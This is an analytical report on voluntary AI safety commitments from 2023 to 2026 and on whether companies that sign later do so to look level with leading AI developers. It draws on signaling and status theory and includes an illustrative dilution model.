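# Voluntary AI safety commitments as a signal of standing: why later companies sign

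## The commitments and who signed them when

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises about testing, security and disclosure that AI companies make without being legally required to. Since 2023, governments including those of the United States and India have collected such promises, often at a summit or a White House event, and published the names of the companies that signed. Some companies signed on the first day, while others signed months later, when they could see who had already done so.

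The clearest case began on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) divides them into four tech giants (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection). Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House called both groups "leading". Cohere trained language models and Stability AI image generators, but Nvidia mainly designed chips, Adobe and Salesforce sold software, and Scale AI prepared training data for others' models. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market (the September version reworded that clause), and few of the eight looked likely to build one. They would not have been fined for declining to sign.

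A company some way behind the leading developers may sign at least partly because its name then appears on the same list as theirs, and outsiders may take it for one of them. In this report, a "claim of parity" is the suggestion, made by signing, that a company is level with the leading developers. Leading developers are those whose best model is at or near the highest capability available when they sign.

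The hypothesis is that later companies sign safety pledges to suggest that their models are as powerful as those of earlier signatories. People normally read a pledge as a sign of care, since customers and regulators can't see how carefully a lab tests its models. But a company that promises to check its models for help with biological weapons may also lead people to think the models might be good enough to provide some. Both inferences can be correct, and a company can mean every word of its pledge and still benefit from looking capable. This is conjecture about motive, and a company's signature isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

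### What a voluntary framework is

A voluntary framework is a public set of safety promises that companies choose to sign and that carries no legal penalty of its own. A government usually convenes it and can decide whom to ask and when. The White House wrote in September 2023 that it had "secured a second round" of commitments and was convening "additional industry leaders", which suggests that it approached the eight companies in that round. If so, their later date may reflect the government's calendar as much as any eagerness to catch up with the first seven.

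Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI by emailing a completed form to the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The company therefore chooses when to sign, apart from the time the Commission needs to confirm the signature. This makes a late signature on the European list somewhat better evidence of a company's own decision than a late signature on the American list.

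Companies that signed in 2023 made eight commitments. They promised to test systems internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and to let outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change. A software company could accept several of these commitments without training a large model.

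The commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit of May 2024 are more demanding. Each signatory undertook to publish its own safety framework, which sets out the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and what the company will do if a model approaches that level. In the extreme case, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which applies only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Other frameworks word the definition differently but share its core idea.

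President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. Signing any of these commitments costs a company almost nothing until it starts doing what it promised.

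A company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks only embarrassment, and only if someone outside the company notices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance, and that in 2023 nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the signatories did or to inform the public about it. It also warns that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) found that it has no penalties, no enforcement mechanism and no rule about who chooses the auditors.

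The EU code is a partial exception because it is tied to a law, the AI Act. Companies that sign must still comply with the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported when the first signatories were named, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must prove compliance in some other way. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), signing streamlines compliance. Every signatory of the code therefore has an administrative reason to sign that is unrelated to looking like OpenAI, which weakens the code as evidence for the claim of parity.

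### The lists

In the table, first signatories are the companies the convener named when it announced the framework. For the EU code, they are the companies on the first list of signatories, published three weeks after the text. Later signatories are companies that joined after that.

| Framework | Date | Convener | First signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | US government (Biden) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple |
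| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | 7 February 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Text 10 July 2025; first list 1 August 2025 | European Commission | Still on the list in September 2026: Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer; xAI for one chapter only. Gone by August 2026: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | By April 2026: Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA. By August 2026: AI Studio Delta |
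| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 19 February 2026 | Indian government | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Sarvam AI, Soket and others | None known |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | US government (Trump) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None by 3 December 2026 |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | President of France | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | None known; still open when announced |

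Nine of the sixteen companies on the 2023 White House list signed after the first seven. Apple signed last, a year after the first group and, as Wang and colleagues note, after the launch of Apple Intelligence. The commitments have outlasted the Biden administration, which collected them. Its executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody has rescinded the commitments.

The Seoul list had grown only once by June 2026, when the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) still gave 7 February 2025 as the date of its last change. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that this update added four companies: the Chinese model developers MiniMax and 01.AI; Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating code and research and says openly that it wants to build artificial general intelligence; and Nvidia. Signatories had undertaken to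 publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris, which began the following Monday. On a strict reading, the four newcomers had just promised a document due within days, though they may have agreed privately some time before the update.

The list of signatories to the European code is the only one known to have shrunk. It began with 26 companies, including little-known ones such as Lawise and Open Hippo. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French software company, had joined, and "re-inventa" had replaced Re-AuditIA, which looks like a change of name. By 1 August eight of the smaller companies were gone and AI Studio Delta had joined, leaving 21. The Commission's page listed the same 21 on 9 September and gave no reason for the removals, so it is unclear whether the eight withdrew, went out of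 business or turned out not to qualify.

A company can also be on that list without having a frontier model. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only that chapter.

### The three frameworks of 2026

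Companies made commitments at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them on 19 February as a shared voluntary framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). It is debatable whether they count as a safety framework. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes two safety commitments, but the minister's account in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* shows that they cover research into how people use AI in practice, to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and evaluations across languages and contexts. The consultancy DGA Group judged in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that safety was not a core theme of the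 summit.

A company can also become associated with better-known developers by signing on the first day, as Sarvam AI, an Indian developer, did at New Delhi alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The first sixteen signatories at Seoul likewise included Naver and Samsung Electronics, neither of which most observers would have ranked with OpenAI in 2024. Later signatories knew whom they were joining, whereas a first signatory may have had to agree before it knew who else would be on the list.

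Six people signed the September accord: the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law-firm summary from late October, still listed six signers. There were also six on 3 December, when officials met the signatories to discuss implementing the accord.

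At that meeting the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company that joined now would presumably face the same deadlines soon after signing, so signing now is more demanding than it would have been in October.

The December report, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), lists "SpaceX" among the six signatories where the September reports list xAI, and some other 2026 reports write "SpaceXAI". All three names refer to xAI. No seventh company had joined, and none of the six had dropped out.

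President Macron's Paris Call is the newest framework and has the most varied first group of signatories, made up of six countries and ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists all ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia, which makes AI video, and Hugging Face, best known for hosting other people's models. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warning of serious problems and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Seoul commitments among the earlier efforts that the signatories say they are building on. The declaration was still open to new endorsements when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, so others may sign later.

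Fifteen companies account for the sixteen known later signatures across all six frameworks, because Nvidia was a later signer of two. Nine of the sixteen belong to the 2023 White House list. The evidence is therefore small and lopsided, and much of any argument about why later companies sign will depend on what happened in Washington in September 2023.

A company can sign one framework late and be among the first to sign another. Nvidia was a later signatory in 2023 and again in 2025, then one of the first six in 2026. Cohere and IBM joined the White House commitments in the second round and were in the opening group at Seoul eight months later. If signing the White House commitments helped them into that group, that is roughly what the claim of parity predicts. But the British and Korean governments may simply have invited companies that had already shown they were willing to sign such commitments,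 and we can't tell from the lists alone which explanation is right.

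## How a signature can suggest equal standing

Outsiders often infer something they can't see from an observable act, which economists call a signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard account, using the example of an employer who must set an applicant's pay before finding out how good the applicant is. The employer can't see ability but can see education, so education serves as the signal and the employer pays according to it.

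A safety pledge could work the same way. Investors, customers, recruits and ministers can't observe how capable a company's models are, but they can see that it has signed, and they might infer capability from that. Whether the inference is sound depends on which companies find it worthwhile to sign.

### What makes a signal informative

Spence's example has two kinds of worker, a weaker one worth 1 to the employer and a stronger one worth 2. Education doesn't make either of them more productive, but an amount of education y costs the weaker worker y, in money and effort, and the stronger worker only y/2.

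Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The weaker worker would have 0.5 left after studying but gets 1 if he doesn't, so he doesn't study. The stronger worker has 1.25 left after studying, which is more than 1, so she does. The employer's guess about educated workers is correct, so he has no reason to change what he pays. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result. This is called a separating outcome because different kinds of worker act differently, which lets the employer tell them apart.

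If education cost both workers the same, they would make the same decision, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Economists call this pooling, and it can happen even when everyone studies. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer pays 1 to anyone below the threshold and the average, 1.5, to anyone who reaches it. As long as reaching it costs less than 0.5, everyone studies. The degrees then carry no information, but a worker who skipped the degree would lose more in wages than he saved. Spence notes that this can happen even when education costs everyone the same. By the same logic, many companies could each have a good reason to sign a pledge even if their signatures didn't help anyone tell them apart.

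Spence points out that a worker can get an education without thinking of it as a signal; he only has to notice that educated people earn more. Signing could likewise make a company appear equal in standing to OpenAI without anyone at the company intending it. Evidence that outsiders infer equal standing from a signature therefore does not show that the company signed to create that impression.

### Why signing alone shows little about capability

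A signature could separate strong developers from weak ones only if signing meant less work for the strong ones. It probably means more, because commitments about frontier models create the most work for the companies that have such models. OpenAI has to test each new model and guard its weights, while a company with no frontier model can sign and carry on much as before. This report calls such a company a follower, meaning a signatory that isn't a leading developer, whether it signed on the first day or a year later.

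Some of the costs do fall more heavily on followers. To write a serious safety framework, a company needs people who know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a leading developer probably employs them already. If every signatory had to do this work properly, signing would begin to separate companies with good safety staff from those without, but a company with a modest model can have good safety staff. More generally, Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can fall with one kind of ability and not with another.

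A company also can't sign more emphatically than another company. Spence describes a similar limit in a variation on his example, where workers can buy education only in lumps of one unit or three. Three units cost the stronger worker more than she gains, and one unit isn't enough to deter the weaker worker from buying it too, so education stops working as a signal even though it still costs the stronger worker less than the weaker one. A company can only do more after signing, for instance by publishing test results it didn't have to.

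Research on AI has mostly asked whether commitments signal good intentions, not whether they signal capability. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks what the receiver of a commitment can reasonably conclude from it. She argues that a promise to behave ethically can't by itself signal ethical intent, because a company that only wants to please customers and regulators can publish the same words as one that means them. She would rather look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle can't leap like that. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too, which makes the warning less reliable. A signature on a voluntary framework is like the frog's colour in that it is much easier to fake than the gazelle's leap.

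CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, is more hopeful about promises. Its *Decoding Intentions* (2023) defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, and distinguishes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. The centre puts public commitments to test and evaluate AI models here.
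- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as when a company accepts continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs come up front but the sender can recover them over time. One example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

A company that signs a voluntary framework ties its hands but spends almost nothing at the time. Joining the 2026 White House accord would also bring instalment costs, because the company would have to keep paying for an auditor. Unlike the costs in Spence's example, these costs fall mostly on companies that break their word. They can help outsiders identify the companies that mean what they promise, but they are little help in judging how powerful those companies' models are.

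Tied hands have limits even as evidence of intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four kinds of signal to governments and asks how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state could promise restraint and break the promise once it was strong enough, if it stood to gain more than it would lose in reputation. The paper also questions the usual assumption that a sender's type stays the same over time. That assumption is doubtful for AI companies too. A company may sign while it is behind and expect to catch up before anyone checks, so its claim to equal standing is partly a forecast. Another may have been near the front when it signed and remain a signatory after falling behind.

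Spence's job applicants have no reputation to protect, because there are many of them and each looks for work only occasionally. In his model, the expense and effort of the signal make it credible, as reputation does for people who are more prominent in their market. AI developers are few, well known and asked for new promises nearly every year. A company caught exaggerating in one framework might find the next one harder to join, so signing carries some risk even when it takes almost no money or effort.

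### What an invitation adds

If signing requires so little of a company, a signature's credibility must come from something else, most likely the government's choice of whom to invite. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can choose to acquire, from indices, such as age, which a person can't change. A White House invitation falls somewhere between the two, because a company can lobby for an invitation but can't issue one to itself. If outsiders believe that the White House invites only companies with powerful models, they can take an invitation as evidence of a powerful model, even if accepting it required little.

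A signature is stronger evidence that a company is a leading developer when the government is more selective about whom it invites to sign. Suppose seven companies lead the field and forty others want to sign alongside them. If the government invites all seven and one in ten of the rest, eleven companies sign, and a signatory picked at random has a 64% chance of being a leading developer. If it invites half of the rest, twenty-seven sign and the chance drops to 26%. Each company makes the same promises and takes on the same burden in both cases.

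Outsiders usually don't know how the government chose which companies to invite. Officials may want wide coverage, companies from their own country, or just companies that will attend. The South Korean government co-hosted the Seoul summit, and two of the first sixteen signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean. Anyone who considers that will infer less about the two companies' standing from their signatures. Companies could sign the European code without an invitation, so their signatures are weaker evidence that anyone in government regards them as important.

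Rosenstock sees a risk that AI developers could "launder" their signals through academic or government channels, so that people mistake a commercial message for a neutral one. She adds that this can happen by accident. When the White House described both groups of 2023 signatories as "leading", it may have had this effect for some companies in the second group. Readers might take the claim that Salesforce is a leading AI company more seriously from the president's staff than from Salesforce itself.

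### Status by association

Podolny (1992), in *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition*, defines a producer's status as how much better people in the market think its product is than its competitors' products. He thinks that status is only loosely linked to actual quality, and that a producer changes how people see it when it forms new ties with others in the market. A high-status producer can make a good of a given quality more cheaply than a low-status one and may earn more from it. He found support for the model in how investment banks priced their underwriting of corporate securities.

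According to AcaWiki's summary, *Networks as the pipes and prisms of the market*, Podolny's later work describes how ties between companies can act as pipes, which carry resources and information from one company to another, or as prisms, which give an audience clues about how good each company is. The 2023 White House signatories promised to share information about risks, so their list was partly a pipe. For a follower whose models pose few of those risks, the list was probably more useful as a prism.

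The closest parallel to a young AI company is a young biotechnology company, because most investors can't judge the science of either. Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels studied biotechnology companies going public. Stuart thinks, according to Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, that investors who can't evaluate a new venture on its short record look for other cues they do understand. According to AcaWiki's *Interorganizational endorsements and the performance of entrepreneurial ventures*, the study argues that young firms use alliances to signal quality when their actual quality is very uncertain. Such research combines the ideas of Spence and Podolny. *How does status affect performance* (2012) observes that many scholars have come to treat status as a signal of quality that people can't observe, but says this view needs refinement.

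An alliance is a much stronger endorsement than a shared list of signatories. An established company that forms an alliance with a small biotechnology firm has chosen that firm and usually has something to lose if the science fails. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI did not choose Adobe or Scale AI as fellow signatories and loses nothing if their models disappoint. The government got them to agree to the document after OpenAI had, so if anyone vouched for the later signatories, it was the White House.

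Podolny's account also suggests that leading developers could lose status by appearing on a long list with lesser companies. He told the Harvard Gazette (2003) that if status depends on who you are connected to, high-status companies that move into lower-status parts of a market "start undercutting their own status". A leading developer may not have been consulted about who else signed, but it can respond by forming a smaller group. According to Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, four of the seven first signatories had already set up an industry forum to support safety research on frontier models. Nothing indicates that they founded it to stand apart from lesser companies. Still, in 2023 the forum's membership was a better guide than the White House list to which companies were building the most powerful models.

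### A simple model of dilution

Each follower that signs makes the list a little less informative, a loss called dilution here. A small model shows how far dilution can go before further followers stop bothering to sign. The model is illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

Suppose that L leading developers and n followers have signed, and that outsiders can't tell which are which. The chance that a given signatory is a leading developer is then

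q1 = L / (L + n).

Outsiders think that a company which hasn't signed has a smaller chance, q0, of being a leading developer. Let V be what it would be worth to a follower if outsiders were certain that it was one. By signing, the follower raises their estimate from q0 to q1, which is worth V(q1 − q0). In return it pays c, the cost of signing. It also runs a risk p that someone will expose it as being well behind, which would cost it D. So a follower gains by signing when

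V(q1 − q0) > c + pD.

This example uses seven leading developers (L = 7), with V = 100, q0 = 0.1 and c = 10. The table shows what happens as followers join, where n includes the follower that is deciding. The last two columns show what each follower has left after subtracting c and allowing for the risk of exposure.

| Followers on the list (n) | Chance that a signatory is a leading developer (q1) | Benefit to each follower | Net gain if pD = 20 | Net gain if pD = 50 |
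|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 67.8 | 37.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 36.7 | 6.7 | −23.3 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 31.2 | 1.2 | −28.8 |
| 11 | 0.39 | 28.9 | −1.1 | −31.1 |

If the expected loss from exposure is 20, ten followers sign and the eleventh does not. If it is 50, two sign and the third is indifferent, because its gain would equal its loss. The benefit is the same in both cases, and only the risk of exposure differs.

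Exposure matters so much because only followers can be exposed as being behind. Leading developers and followers face the same c, so the expected loss pD has to separate them, as the extra cost of education does in Spence's example. If pD is zero, twenty-seven followers sign before the twenty-eighth is indifferent, at which point only about one signatory in five is a leading developer. If pD is above 67.5, no follower signs, and the list separates the two kinds of company perfectly. In between, a signature carries some information, and how much depends largely on how likely people are to check.

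Dilution also hurts the followers already on the list. When the exposure cost is 20, the first follower to sign gains 47.5 while it is the only one. Once ten followers have signed, each gains 1.2. A company that has just signed would therefore want the government to stop inviting others, and a government that wanted its list to mean something would want to stop too.

The number of leading developers in the first group also affects how many followers gain by signing. Suppose an observer thinks that only four of the first seven signers are leading developers and the other three are followers. With an exposure cost of 20, only two more followers would gain by signing, and the next would be indifferent, because the mixed first group had already partly diluted the framework when the government announced it.

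Nine companies joined the White House list after the first seven. That is close to the ten in the example, but only by coincidence. A different value for V would have given a different number, and the government, rather than the companies, probably decided how many could join.

It's hard to say how large pD is for real companies. The chance of exposure rises when independent testers publish results, or when a journalist notices that a signatory has no AI model to which the commitments apply. But a company that signs quietly has made no explicit claim about its models, so there isn't much to expose. If pD is small, the model predicts that any list open to all will fill up with followers. The long first list of the European code fits this prediction, but those companies also had an administrative reason to sign. The Seoul list has hardly grown, though when a government controls who can join,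 a short list may only mean that it invited few companies.

The model also holds q0 at 0.1, but outsiders may think less of companies that haven't signed once most others have, which would push more of them to sign. It leaves out every other reason for signing, including a wish to make AI safer. And it treats all the names on the list as equally unfamiliar, though most people who read the 2023 list would have known that Adobe makes design software.

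Rosenstock describes a similar decline without numbers. Once people reward a signal that companies can send without having the quality behind it, companies send it to get the reward and the signal loses its meaning. But some false signals can last a long time. If a shop sells a bag of rice marked 5 kg that weighs only 2 kg, the customer stops trusting the shop but still trusts kilograms. Similarly, a few overrated signatories could stay on a list for years if most of the other signatories deserved to be there.

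### Who would need the signature to tell them anything

Anyone can compare companies' models by their scores on public benchmarks, which are standard tests. Both developers and independent groups publish the results. A reader could therefore reasonably object that a signature adds nothing, because the scores will show if a company's model is two years behind, even if the company signed at a White House ceremony.

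The objection seems right for people who read benchmarks. They rate a follower's chance of being a leading developer at close to zero whether or not it has signed, so it gains nothing from them by signing. The benefit of signing therefore depends on how much of V, the value of looking like a leading developer, comes from people who don't consult benchmarks. If half of V comes from them and the exposure cost is 20, the benefit of signing is half as large, so two followers sign and the third is indifferent, as when the exposure cost was 50. At the same exposure cost of 20, no follower signs to claim parity if less than about 39% of V comes from people who don't consult benchmarks.

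Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, extend Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. The better-informed employers profit by hiring some able workers who didn't signal. This suggests that even when public information makes a signal useless with expert audiences, it can still be useful with others. Kurlat and Scheuer also find that workers' decisions about education and employers' use of their expertise reinforce each other, so the same market can settle into more than one outcome, some better than others. Different audiences for AI companies may likewise interpret a signature differently, and their interpretations may change over time.

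Investors range from funds that can demand a company's accounts and hire engineers to test its models, to small shareholders who see little beyond earnings reports and headlines. A fund about to put a billion dollars into an AI developer is unlikely to care whether the developer signed a pledge. A small Salesforce shareholder and some analysts who cover software companies might take Salesforce's signature as further evidence that the company is keeping up in AI.

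Customers can often compare models themselves. An engineering team can try three on its own work in an afternoon. But the people who approve the purchase may be lawyers or managers who want to know whether the supplier is respectable, and they are more likely to have heard of a White House commitment than of a particular benchmark. Recruits also vary in how much they know. Researchers read papers and have friends at other companies, which probably makes them the hardest audience to impress. An applicant for a sales job knows less and may rely more on how newspapers describe the company.

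Ministers get most of their information from their officials. Some governments have institutes that test models before release, and officials there can learn more than any benchmark shows. Officials elsewhere may have little technical help. CSET warns that officials can misread signals if they lack the context to assess capabilities in different areas of technology. A minister's mistake may also last longer than a customer's, because ministers decide whom to invite to the next summit, and the company's attendance then becomes new evidence of its importance.

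All of this is reasoning about who could be misled. There seems to be no survey of which investors, buyers or ministers consult benchmarks, so the real figure could be above or below two-fifths. The claim of parity is more plausible for several of the later signatories of 2023, such as Nvidia and Scale AI, whose main business wasn't selling general-purpose models. A reader who looked for them in a table of benchmark scores would often have found no entry, and people are less likely to notice a missing entry than a bad score.

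Another reply to the objection is that a signature may show that a company has access to government, which no benchmark measures. Such access had clear commercial value in 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an executive order on 2 June called on American AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Three days later, a national security directive ordered government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A company on good terms with Washington could hope to hear about such measures early, and perhaps to soften them. Lobbyists reportedly got the testing period shortened from 90 days.

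Customers also respond to a company's standing with the government. After a clash with Anthropic, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth demanded that other companies stop doing business with it. Several defence contractors began moving to other suppliers, as CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reported, even though the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's technology on its own classified systems. Anthropic's models were no worse than before, so the contractors could not have found a reason to leave in benchmark results.

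The episode shows that a company can lose business when it falls out with a government, but not that it gains any by signing a pledge. Anthropic was among the first signatories at the White House in 2023 and again at Seoul, and neither signature protected it. A signature is evidence of good relations when the company signs, and those relations can change within months.

A chip designer or a software company might want to look well connected in Washington without wanting anyone to think that it trains frontier models. If later companies sign for this reason, they are not claiming to be level with the leading developers, and benchmarks give no reason to doubt this motive.

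## What the wording and the announcements let a later signatory say

A company that signs a safety framework makes the promises written in it, but its name on the list may suggest much more. If later companies sign to look like OpenAI's equals, that impression could come from the framework's text, the government's descriptions of them, or their own announcements.

On 1 August, six weeks before the second round, the blogger Losey (2023) predicted in *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI* that other companies would sign the White House commitments, if only "to claim that their generative technologies are now of the same level" as those of the first seven. He thought the commitments covered models equivalent to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, as well as more powerful ones. On that reading, most of the promises would have been pointless for a company without such a model,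 so signing would imply that it had one. The clause on which models were covered set a higher bar than Losey thought, and the White House rewrote it before the next companies signed.

### The two White House texts

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits its model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". To show where that frontier lay, it lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan, and DALL-E 2 for image generation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. Fist (2023), of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, pointed out that they therefore excluded any system only as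 capable as GPT-4.

The eight companies that joined in September signed a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Its promises about particular models apply to any model more powerful than the signing company's most advanced one. The table compares the two texts.

| Part of the text | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI | Generative AI (foundation) models |
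| Differences between companies | No mention | Responsibilities depend on a company's role, and risk management on each system's capabilities |
| Scope of promises about particular models | Models more powerful than the industry frontier, with five existing models as examples | Models more powerful than the signatory's own best; no examples |
| 1. Testing | Companies give significant attention to a list of risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Same list, but only where relevant to the model's capabilities and use; mentions privacy law, regulations and contracts |
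| 2. Sharing information | No such limits | Must be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contracts |
| 3 to 8 | Same wording | Same wording |

The scope clause affects five of the eight commitments: testing models, protecting their weights, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, marking AI-generated images and audio, and publishing reports on new models. The other three, on sharing information about risks, studying AI's effects on society and using AI on large problems, apply to every signatory, whatever model it has.

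Suppose that, on an invented scale where GPT-4 scores 100, a company's best model scores 60 and its next flagship will score 70. (Neither text explains how to judge which of two models is more powerful overall.) Under the July text, the company could release the new model without testing it or publishing anything about it, because 70 is below 100. Under the September text, because 70 is above 60, it would have to test the model internally and with outside experts, guard the weights before release, and publish a report on what the model can and can't do. These duties apply again to each new flagship, but not to cheaper models that are less powerful than the company's best.

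It is harder to tell when this company would have reached the July threshold. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the promises apply once the company releases a model better than GPT-4. It could also mean the time of each release, in which case the threshold would rise whenever a competitor released something better, and a company that stayed behind the leader would not have to keep its promises about particular models.

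The two texts required much the same of OpenAI in 2023, since its best model was also the best in the industry. The difference mattered more to Inflection, one of the first seven signatories. Wang and colleagues report that the White House modified the scope when it announced the second round, but neither text explains whether the change also applied to companies that had already signed. If it didn't, Inflection could have released a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it, while Cohere, which joined less than two months later, would have had to test a model of the same strength.

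### A higher cost and a smaller claim

The revision required more work from followers that sign, at least on paper. In the dilution model, with an exposure cost of 20, sixteen followers sign if the signing cost is 0, ten if it is 10, and six if it is 20. A government could therefore discourage companies from signing for show by requiring more work from signatories.

It is uncertain how much work the September text created. A company has to test only for risks relevant to the model, and it can cite its contracts as a reason not to share information. It also doesn't have to hold back a model because of bad test results. Ee and O'Brien noted that the July commitments didn't specify how test results would affect release decisions, and the September version added nothing on this.

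The revision also changed what a signature implies. Read literally, the July text commits a company to test a model only if it builds one more powerful than GPT-4. Any company could make that promise truthfully, but one that didn't expect to build such a model would have little reason to. A company that signed the July text therefore suggested that it expected to pass the frontier before long.

A company that signed the September text suggested only that it expected to improve on its own best model. Nearly every AI developer expects that, including those years behind OpenAI. Losey's argument therefore applies less well to the eight companies whose signing he was predicting than to the July signatories, whose text he had read. If the eight had wanted wording that made them look advanced, the July version would have required less of them and been more impressive.

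What the change shows about the companies' motives depends on who asked for it. If the companies did, they gave up a flattering clause and took on more work, which counts against the idea that they signed to look like leading developers. If the White House insisted, the change is weak evidence of what the companies wanted. Neither the revised text nor the White House announcement of the second round gives a reason for it.

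The July scope would have left several of the eight with almost nothing to do, and officials may have wanted the new promises to matter. The added sentence about companies' different roles suits a group that included a chip designer and a supplier of training data. The new references to contracts would help companies that handle their customers' data, so the companies may have requested them. These are all inferences from the text, and both sides may have got something they wanted.

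Even after the revision, the scope clause didn't fit every company. A company that has never produced a model has no "most advanced model" to compare a new one with. Its first model might count automatically, or the clause might not apply at all. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that stricter security for model weights seems inappropriate to ask of companies that largely don't develop models.

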